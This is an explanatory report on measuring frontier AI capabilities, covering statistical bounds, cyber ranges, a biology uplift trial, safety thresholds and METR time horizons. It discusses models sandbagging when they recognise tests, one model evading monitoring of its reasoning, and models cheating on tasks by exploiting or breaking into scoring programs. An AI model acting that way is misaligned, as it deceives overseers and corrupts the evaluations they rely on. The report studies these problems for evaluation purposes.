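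Newer models also reached higher scores at large budgets, mostly by solving harder tasks and solving tasks more reliably. If a developer tests with the same small budget every year, it may underestimate each new model's capabilities by more than it underestimated the previous model's.

Elicitation can also give the model help that a real user wouldn't have. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 9.3 points when the model got no feedback and 25.2 points when the software told it whether each answer was right. Such feedback is realistic in a hacking test, because an attacker usually finds out whether a break-in has worked, but someone with a difficult medical question doesn't get it. McFadyen and colleagues also counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, even if the model later changed its answer. That scoring method is suitable for finding the best possible performance,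 but not for estimating what an ordinary user would get.

AISI uses a much smaller token budget to compare models over time. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI acknowledges that this understates what models can do, but without the limit, the newest models succeed too often for AISI to measure the trend. The results are useful for tracking progress, but a developer shouldn't use them to rule out a dangerous ability.

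### Showing an ability and ruling it out

As in red teaming, one success shows that the model has the ability, once the testers have ruled out a leaked answer or a scoring error. Failures are harder to interpret, because the model might have succeeded on the next run or with a better prompt.

Suppose the cut-off is a 10% success rate and a model fails all 20 runs (a constructed example). The 95% upper bound is the success rate at which 20 failures in a row would have only a 5% chance of happening:

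(1 − p)^20 = 0.05

The upper bound is 13.9%, so the test hasn't ruled out a rate above the cut-off. With 29 failures in 29 runs, the upper bound would be 9.8%, just below the cut-off. The bound is one-sided because the testers only want to know how high the rate could be.

A plan that allows no successes will often fail a model that is well below the cut-off. If the true success rate is 2%, the chance of 29 failures in a row is only 56%. The testers can make such mistakes less common by planning more runs and allowing one success:

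| Cut-off | Successes allowed | Runs needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is a fifth of the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 29 | 56% |
| 10% | 1 | 46 | 77% |
| 5% | 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 5% | 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 1% | 0 | 299 | 55% |

The testers have to choose the plan before they start. If they planned 29 runs but would extend the test to 46 after seeing one success, a model with a true rate of 10% would have a 7% chance of passing at either 29 or 46 runs, instead of at most 5%.

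The bound covers only chance variation between independent runs of the same task under the same conditions. It doesn't cover other tasks, better tools, a larger budget, a more skilled attacker or repeated attacks. At a success rate of 9.8%, pass@10 is 64%, so if the threat involves ten attempts, the testers should set the cut-off for pass@10.

The bound also doesn't show that the proxy task resembles the real threat. To show that, testers need the kind of argument Shah and colleagues call an "inability" safety case, which combines the test results with an account of how the ability could lead to harm.

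### When a model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*, or behave more safely than it would in ordinary use. Repeating the test wouldn't help in either case, since 29 deliberate failures, for example, produce the same 9.8% bound as 29 real ones.

The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. He concludes it is safe to assume that future versions will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course. That goes beyond the finding, which covers only two models. Recognising a test also isn't evidence that a model changed its behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra's scores fell slightly on one set of biology tests, but chance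 could explain that as easily as sandbagging.

Testers can check the reasoning a model writes before it answers for signs that it knows it is being tested. But OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of that reasoning in some tests, so the absence of such signs is only weak evidence that the model is unaware. Testers can also run the same tasks with and without obvious clues that they are a test. A higher score without the clues would suggest sandbagging. If the scores are the same, the model may be trying equally hard both times, or it may have recognised both versions as tests.

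A model's awareness that it is being tested casts less doubt on a success than on a failure. If a model breaks into a system during a test, it has the ability whether or not it recognised the test. Results that appear to show safety need additional evidence.

### A simulated attack on a company network

AISI built a *cyber range*, a simulated network for testing attacks, called "The Last Ones". A full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, an early checkpoint (a version saved during development) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. No earlier model had completed it. A later checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10 runs.

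These results are enough to establish whether a model can complete the attack in this simulation, but not which checkpoint is better at it. The exact 95% interval for the success rate is about 7% to 65% for the early checkpoint and 26% to 88% for the later one. If the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. Detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60% would take about 40 runs of each checkpoint.

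AISI reports that the later checkpoint was stronger. That checkpoint also finished 3 of 10 runs on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which the early one couldn't complete. This makes AISI's conclusion more plausible, but the number of runs is still small.

The early checkpoint's result also shows why evaluators should judge whether a model can do a task separately from whether it can do it often enough. If a policy's cut-off were a 10% success rate on this range, 3 successes in 10 wouldn't quite establish that the early checkpoint had crossed it, because the interval starts at 7%, but the later checkpoint's 6 successes would be enough.

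AISI also reports the average number of steps completed. The early checkpoint averaged 22 of 32, and the next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The early checkpoint's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its other seven runs must have averaged about 18. Most of its six-step lead over Opus 4.6 therefore comes from the runs it finished.

The average number of steps completed is more useful for tracking progress, since it can rise long before any model finishes. It also uses information from every run, which helps when runs are expensive. But the steps aren't equally hard, and an average of 22 could come from a model that always gets stuck at step 22. If the threat is a complete takeover, the number of finished runs is the better measure. If stealing data halfway through would already do serious harm, the testers should count the runs that reach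 that point.

More tokens might change the result for some models. AISI expected the early checkpoint to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues analysed five runs of the later checkpoint and found that its average number of steps levelled off before the limit, at a high value but below 32.

The range is also easier to attack than many real networks because it has no active defenders, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the attack starts with access to the network. AISI concludes that the early checkpoint could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but that the results can't show whether it could attack well-defended ones. OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns well-defended systems, so these results can't establish whether a model has met it.

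### A randomised trial with novices

For biological threats, the question is often how much a model would help a person, which is called its *uplift*. Measuring uplift requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory.

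One study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and had to work out which materials to use. The main outcome was whether they completed three tasks that model part of the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus used in research. Staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

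Four of 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with 5 of 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. If a policy defined dangerous uplift as a doubling of the success rate, this trial couldn't rule it out.

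The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Other measures suggest that AI did help somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group. The difference wasn't quite statistically significant (P = 0.059), though it was among participants who attended nearly all the sessions (P = 0.025). The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already completed the earlier ones.

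After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks in the trial, including pipetting and measuring RNA. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They treat the top of that range as a probable upper limit on the effect. This limit applies to the average novice using mid-2025 AI models and depends on assumptions about how similar the tasks are.

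The trial measured how much novices benefited from the models, and more skilled users might have benefited more. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. But participants who used AI more heavily weren't clearly more successful at growing cells, and the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences, so better prompting might not have been enough.

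Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk from leading models. Their trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. The results are still a useful correction to written tests, on which leading models had already outperformed experts. A high score on questions about laboratory work doesn't establish that a novice could do the work with the model's help.

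### How OpenAI and Anthropic reach a verdict

A *system card* is a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's cards use two capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, CB-1 and the higher CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that a model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, while a model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

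For Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, Anthropic based its verdict partly on the model's weaknesses. Opus 5.5's results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1, and it hadn't improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2. This reasoning makes sense if an expert's job requires all the missing skills, but it also requires a judgement about which weaknesses an attacker could work around.

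Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, according to its *Announcements*. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes system card results from teams of experts who used the model on two scientific problems. Of the 16 participants in each scenario, 13 in one and 14 in the other said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

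Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. The blogger agrees, but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what higher number would have changed the decision. The complaint is fair because, although readers can see that the model saves experts time and that its plans are still poor, they can't tell how Anthropic would weigh a feasibility score of 5 against 30 days of saved work.

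OpenAI also used judgement to assess GPT-6 Astra. It first said that the model might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. After gathering more evidence and running more tests, it announced on 1 September 2026 that it believed the model had met the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, separates the tests it used to assess each threshold from "additional informational assessments". This separation makes it harder to give a convenient result more weight afterwards, but listing the relevant tests doesn't set a cut-off.

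OpenAI placed both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, at Critical for hacking and at High, the level below Critical, for biology and chemistry. Only Astra reached High for AI self-improvement. Closely related models can therefore have the same rating in some areas and different ratings in another, and a single score for overall danger would hide where they differ.

### Whether to fix a number

Most developers describe their thresholds in words. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) compare the hacking thresholds in several companies' policies and find phrases such as "meaningful uplift". The AI company Magic is an exception because its threshold includes a number, a tenfold reduction in an expert attacker's cost of finding new security flaws. But the same threshold refers to a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure and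 gives no figure for that chance.

Fixed numbers would let outsiders check whether a company had kept its promises. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety policies of 12 companies, and every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Vague terms make it hard to predict a company's decisions or to see when it has weakened its standards. A California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own policy, but it remains unclear what counts as a violation. With a numerical cut-off, a company can also see a score approaching it and prepare safeguards in advance.

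However, a numerical cut-off can quickly become outdated. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks in AISI's narrower set of hacking tests, even with the 2.5-million-token limit, so a cut-off on those tasks couldn't distinguish it from a much more dangerous model. Scores also depend on how testers run the benchmark. If a policy set a cut-off of 50% on a benchmark without specifying a token budget, a company could keep a model below it by ending attempts early. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that leaving companies some discretion may be practical while the science is so uncertain.

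People can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a clear numerical cut-off. For AI research, Anthropic considers whether AI has produced a sustained doubling of the pace of its development work. The Opus 5.5 card reported that Anthropic's internal measures showed no such doubling. In November, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. The blogger thezvi argues that after this estimate, Anthropic couldn't confidently say that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold. But METR's estimate was for a different internal model, which complicates the comparison. The numerical cut-off is still an improvement on a term like "meaningful uplift", because the dispute is now about measurement rather than what the threshold means.

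Researchers also disagree over what the number should measure. Gekker and colleagues prefer a level of ability, because experts can more easily agree on whether a model has reached it. Jackson and colleagues object to relying on ability alone, because the danger also depends on attackers' goals and on how well their targets can defend themselves. They propose combining evidence about all of these in a *Bayesian network*, a model of how the probability of one event depends on others. This would be closer to measuring the harm that people care about, but the result would depend on many uncertain estimates, so two teams that agreed on every test score could still calculate very different risks.

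A company could reduce these problems by limiting the number's role. It would publish the cut-off together with the tasks, tools, token budget and number of runs. A model that crossed the cut-off would automatically get the stronger safeguards, and executives couldn't overrule the result. Before the company cleared a model that stayed below the cut-off, experts would have to explain in writing why better elicitation, a more realistic task or accounting for possible sandbagging wouldn't change the verdict.

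## Testing whether one scale can serve all three uses

Item response theory places systems and tasks on the same scale, systems by ability and tasks by difficulty. If those positions are right, a buyer can compare two systems by the distance between them, a researcher can see which tasks are too easy, and anyone can calculate a system's chance of success on a given task. These decisions would then not need separate metrics.

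METR, the non-profit that studied research at Anthropic, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, which outsiders can understand. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

In a constructed example, a system has a 50% horizon of 2 hours, and its success rate falls steadily as tasks get longer. One curve is enough for all three decisions:

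- A company that can accept a 20% failure rate can give the system tasks of up to 24 minutes.
- A buyer can see that a rival with a 4-hour horizon is better at every task length, provided that its success rate falls equally fast.
- A researcher can see that a benchmark of tasks shorter than five minutes is too easy, because the system would succeed at least 94% of the time.

The scale can also compare systems that have never attempted the same tasks, which a paired comparison can't do.

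### How METR computes a time horizon

METR uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR times skilled professionals on the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time, often because too few people completed them.

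Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P = σ(b × log₂(h / t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how much the success rate falls each time the task length doubles. The example above has a slope of 0.6. (METR writes the formula with natural logarithms, so its slopes are 1.44 times as large.) Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

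t = h × (1/p − 1)^(0.69/b)

A 2-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work unsupervised. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The human times also come from people who are new to the project, so a 2-hour task is closer to what a freelancer could do in two hours than to what someone who knows the code could do.

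### When the ranking depends on the success rate

Two systems with different slopes can switch rank when the required success rate changes. In a constructed example, system A has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.4, and system B has a 50% horizon of 3 hours and a slope of 1.0.

| Task length | A succeeds | B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 83% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 69% | 83% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 40% |
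| 16 hours | 31% | 8% |

A has the longer 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon is only about 22 minutes, compared with about 69 minutes for B. B is better on every task shorter than about two and a half hours, and it has the longer horizon at any success rate above 57%. B is therefore the better choice for a company that wants routine work done reliably, while A is better for a research team that can discard failed attempts at day-long problems.

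Such reversals may be less common among real models than their fitted slopes suggest. In March 2026, METR compared several ways of fitting the curve by how well each predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. Giving every model the same slope worked best, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that this usually beats separate slopes. Much of the variation in METR's fitted slopes is therefore probably noise. If all slopes are equal, the model with the longer 50% horizon also has the longer horizon at every other success rate. With so few tasks, though, a shared slope could predict best even if the true slopes differ somewhat, so a buyer who needs 80% reliability should still look at the results on short tasks.

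Separate slopes cause another problem for rankings, because a model's horizon can fall when the model improves. METR took the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled. The failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallow. Without them it became steeper, so it stayed above 80% for longer tasks but dropped to 50% at a shorter task length. A shared slope largely removes this problem, because an extra success then shifts the whole curve towards longer tasks.

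### How precise a horizon is

The interval around one model's horizon is usually too wide to support a decision based on a cut-off. In January 2026, METR published a list of the measure's limits, written by one of the researchers who created the measure. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If a safety policy set a cut-off at 8 hours, this result would not establish whether the model was above or below it.

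The problem grows as models become able to solve the hardest tasks in the suite. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The model solved some of the hardest tasks, so the suite provided little evidence of where its success rate would drop. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, but according to the January list, it still makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. A few tasks can change the result a lot. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it hadn't trained the model on those tasks, and METR suspects the model is simply good at the optimisation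 problems among them.

METR reads the 80% horizon off the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, so better results on very hard tasks can make the curve shallower and lower the 80% figure. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI progress, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph of 50% success doesn't address reliability at all. He also points out that when a suite is too easy at 50% success, models still have room to improve at 80% or 95%. A benchmark that is saturated for one purpose can therefore still be useful for another.

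Many jobs need a success rate above 80%. According to the January list, some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, and measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. That estimate is plausible, since it also takes about 300 successes in a row to rule out a 1% failure rate. METR has 228 tasks in total. The tasks would also have to be nearly flawless. If 2% were broken, no model could score 99%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

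The formula still gives a 99% horizon, which in the constructed example is about 5 seconds for system A and 7 minutes for system B. With real models, such figures would depend almost entirely on the shape of the curve, because there would be hardly any data to check them against.

### A typical task and a random task

Tasks of the same length can require different amounts of skill from both people and models. METR reports that an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon therefore can't replace pass^k for a user who needs the same task done correctly every time.

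The forum post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. It distinguishes an 80% chance of success on a *typical* task, one of average difficulty for its length, from an 80% chance on a *random* task of that length. Suppose a model succeeds on 98% of easy one-hour tasks, 80% of typical ones and 25% of hard ones, and each kind makes up a third of all one-hour tasks. Its success rate is 80% on a typical task but only 68% on a random one, so random tasks would have to be shorter than an hour for it to reach 80%.

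The distinction is sound, and a company that can't tell in advance which tasks are hard should want the figure for random tasks. But the post was wrong that METR reports the figure for typical tasks. METR staff replied in the comments that they fit their curve to the results of all tasks, easy and hard. In the example, they would fit it to the 68%. The author withdrew the claim that METR's method gives the figure for typical tasks, but also doubted that it gives the figure for random tasks.

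The size of the gap is also doubtful. For one recent model, probably Claude Opus 4.5, the post's analysis gave an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes for typical tasks and 5 minutes for random ones, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. But a statistician who works with METR built a similar model, also for random tasks, and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the post had treated errors in the estimated task lengths as differences in difficulty. If an expert guesses that a 20-minute task takes two hours, the task will look surprisingly easy for its length. He said that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had completed them. The tenfold gap therefore depends heavily on how an analyst handles those guesses, so it isn't a reliable correction to METR's figures.

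### Whether an hour always means the same thing

Equal steps on the scale don't always require equal improvements. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data with a flexible curve instead of assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take 2 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold.

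Their curve predicted results on unseen task families better than the shared-slope version on all 12 scores they used, including versions of the Brier score and log loss. They also found that METR's horizons look almost identical to their own ability estimates once both are on the same scale. This supports ranking models by their horizons, but it also suggests that the horizons work better as ability scores than as literal task lengths, especially for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

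Horizons differ much more between kinds of work. According to the January list, horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. The same list gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about 2 minutes for making coffee in the real world. A buyer can't apply a software horizon to office work without knowing which of these kinds of work it resembles.

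Even within AI research, success rates vary widely by kind of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its coding agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The success rate ranged from 25% for writing the code that runs finished models to 79% for monitoring training runs. Task length may account for some of that range, since OpenAI's summary doesn't compare the kinds of work on tasks of equal length.

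These figures imply a 50% horizon of less than about three hours on OpenAI's own work. By contrast, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish METR tasks that take people about a working week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from company data like OpenAI's that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's staff used several models and the company estimated the task lengths and successes. But the gap is more than tenfold, which is too large for a manager to ignore when deciding which tasks to hand over.

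METR has started to test work that is harder to score. On 20 November 2026 it published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update on models' ability to do AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If a model can do a week of programming but can't do a shorter task that requires judgement, no single length of human time describes what it can do.

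### How to score an attempt that cheats

A model can pass a task's automatic checks without doing the task, for example by exploiting a mistake in the scoring program. The rule for scoring such attempts can shift a model's time horizon by more than the gap between two generations of models. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated suspected cheating.

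A hypothetical example shows why the effect is so large. A model makes 100 attempts at 8-hour tasks, succeeding honestly in 40, cheating in 30 and failing in 30. Its slope is 0.4, close to the slope that METR's figures imply for Opus 4.6.

| Cheating counts as | Success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 40% | 4 hours |
| Nothing (left out) | 57% | 13 hours |
| Success | 70% | 35 hours |

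The horizon becomes almost nine times as long when the success rate less than doubles, because on a shallow curve a small change in success corresponds to a large change in task length. Two of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were also far longer than METR's longest task, so they came from extending the curve past the data.

How to score cheating depends on the decision. A company that wants finished work should count cheating as failure, because it doesn't get what it asked for. For a capability threshold, cheating should count as a missing result, since the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Leaving those attempts out would be fair only if the model cheated equally often on tasks it could and couldn't do. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, leaving them out makes it look more capable than it is. Testers should instead close the loophole and run the task again. If the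 model cheated by breaking into the scoring system, the attempt is direct evidence of hacking ability, even though it failed as a programming task.

Comparing two models requires scoring cheating by the same rule for both, but the choice of rule can still change the ranking. If one model cheats often and the other never does, the first could rank lower when cheating counts as failure and higher when it counts as success. The evaluator should report the ranking under both rules, along with each model's rate of cheating.

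Finding the cheating also takes work. METR flags suspicious attempts with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, then several people review them and decide the final score. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a second-hand summary, reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. If that is right, an unreviewed score would be least reliable on the tasks that matter most for the newest models.

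### METR's defence of the trend

METR's researchers don't claim that any one model's horizon is precise. According to the January list, the most important result is the slope of the long-run trend, along with the date it implies for a horizon of one working month. At the time, the horizon was doubling every six to seven months, which put that date in 2030.

The trend can be accurate even when the horizons are wrong. If METR had overestimated every task length by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. The horizons also range from seconds to hours, so a factor-of-two error in one of them hardly changes the slope.

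*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The analysis did not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the long tasks look too short and the doubling time wrong as well.

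A reliable past trend doesn't determine future growth. In the forum post on METR's data, four growth curves fitted the models tested on the newer task suite about equally well. With steady exponential growth, the average forecast for a one-month horizon at 50% success was September 2028. With accelerating growth it was November 2027, and with growth that levels off, models almost never reached that horizon. A METR researcher objected that some of these curves would fit older models, going back to 2019, badly. The author then added the available older data, and the four curves still fitted about equally well. Faisal reports that the November update put the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months, much shorter than in the original trend.

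METR's defence is convincing for forecasting, but forecasting isn't one of the three uses that a single scale was meant to serve. A company can't use a doubling time to decide whether to give a model a particular task, and a doubling time can't settle a close comparison between two models. A benchmark's makers can, however, use it to estimate how soon they will need harder tasks.

### An index without a human unit

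The Epoch Capabilities Index does not use a human unit, so it can cover more kinds of work. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) describes the method. It fits the two-parameter model of item response theory to the available scores, but treats each whole benchmark as one item and uses the system's score in place of its chance of success. In a constructed example where every discrimination is 1, benchmark X has a difficulty of 0 and benchmark Y has a difficulty of 3. A system that scores 88% on X has an ability of 2. A second system that has taken only Y and scores 50% has an ability of 3, so it ranks higher, and the model predicts that it would score 95% on X. The comparison works only if other systems have taken both benchmarks.

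Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* describes the index as a scale for comparing models over time, and the index suits that purpose. It is less useful for judging how hard a benchmark is, because a single number for each benchmark, like an average score, hides how difficulty varies among its items.

The index is weakest for decisions at a cut-off. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, so a reader cannot tell from an ability of 3 which tasks a model can do at work. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as the trade-off for combining many benchmarks.

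The same model can also look different on the two scales. Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of METR's suite in May 2026, and some commentators took this as a sign of a sudden jump. Marcus replied that Mythos was close to the existing trend on the Epoch index. Both claims can be true if the model improved more at programming than at other work, although METR's wide intervals could also explain the difference.

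An index like this can still help test one threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, a doubling of the pace of its AI development. That threshold concerns speed, so the index's unit doesn't need a meaning outside the test. METR estimates from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index that progress at Anthropic has sped up by a factor of 1.9. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the estimate's 95% interval as 1.5 to 2.8. That includes 2, so the index alone doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's wider report that it had. She works at METR but was giving her own opinion.

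The factor of 1.9 would stay the same if Epoch AI or Anthropic changed the zero or the unit of the index. But it reflects progress accurately only if equal distances on the index represent equal amounts of progress. If the newest benchmarks stretched the upper part of the scale, a steady rate of progress would look like an acceleration. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch in METR's data, which shows that this kind of distortion happens.

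### Conditions for a single scale

Nguyen and Fithian propose five questions for any scale that measures ability in an outside unit such as human time. First, are the tasks representative of real ones? Second, does one number for each system and one for each task describe the results well? Third, does the unit have the same clear meaning for every task, and can people measure it accurately? Fourth, does it predict how hard tasks are for AI? Fifth, do equal steps mean the same thing everywhere on the scale? They assume the answer to the first three is yes for METR's data and test only the last two. The guessed task lengths and the differences between kinds of work suggest that a yes is harder to justify for the first three.

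The conditions also depend on what someone wants to use the scale for:

| Decision | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Acting at a cut-off | The tasks resemble the user's own, there are enough of them at that length to measure the required success rate, and the rule for cheating fits the purpose |
| Choosing between systems | The systems' success curves don't cross in the range that matters, and the gap between them is larger than the noise |
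| Judging difficulty | The unit predicts what models find hard, and the test includes tasks that the best system fails |

A company could meet most of these conditions within one narrow kind of work. Suppose it collects several hundred of its own programming tasks, records how long its staff took on each, and runs two agents on the same tasks. If the agents' success rates fall equally fast as tasks get longer, one curve for each agent would show which agent is better, which tasks the company can hand over at 80% success, and when the collection has become too easy. A scale for all intellectual work would have to meet the same conditions across programming, using a screen and judging arguments. In results so far, models' horizons in these areas are far apart.

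Even then, someone would have to choose the success rate, because the scale doesn't measure how serious a failure would be or how much an attempt costs. An 80% chance may be enough for a programmer whose tests catch every mistake, but far too low for a hospital that can't check the result.

METR has developed a separate metric for spending decisions. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Below it, the agent is cheaper. METR tested six models on speeding up the training of a small language model, a task on which people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so a research manager with $10,000 to spend on that problem would have done better to hire a person, regardless of the agents' time horizons.
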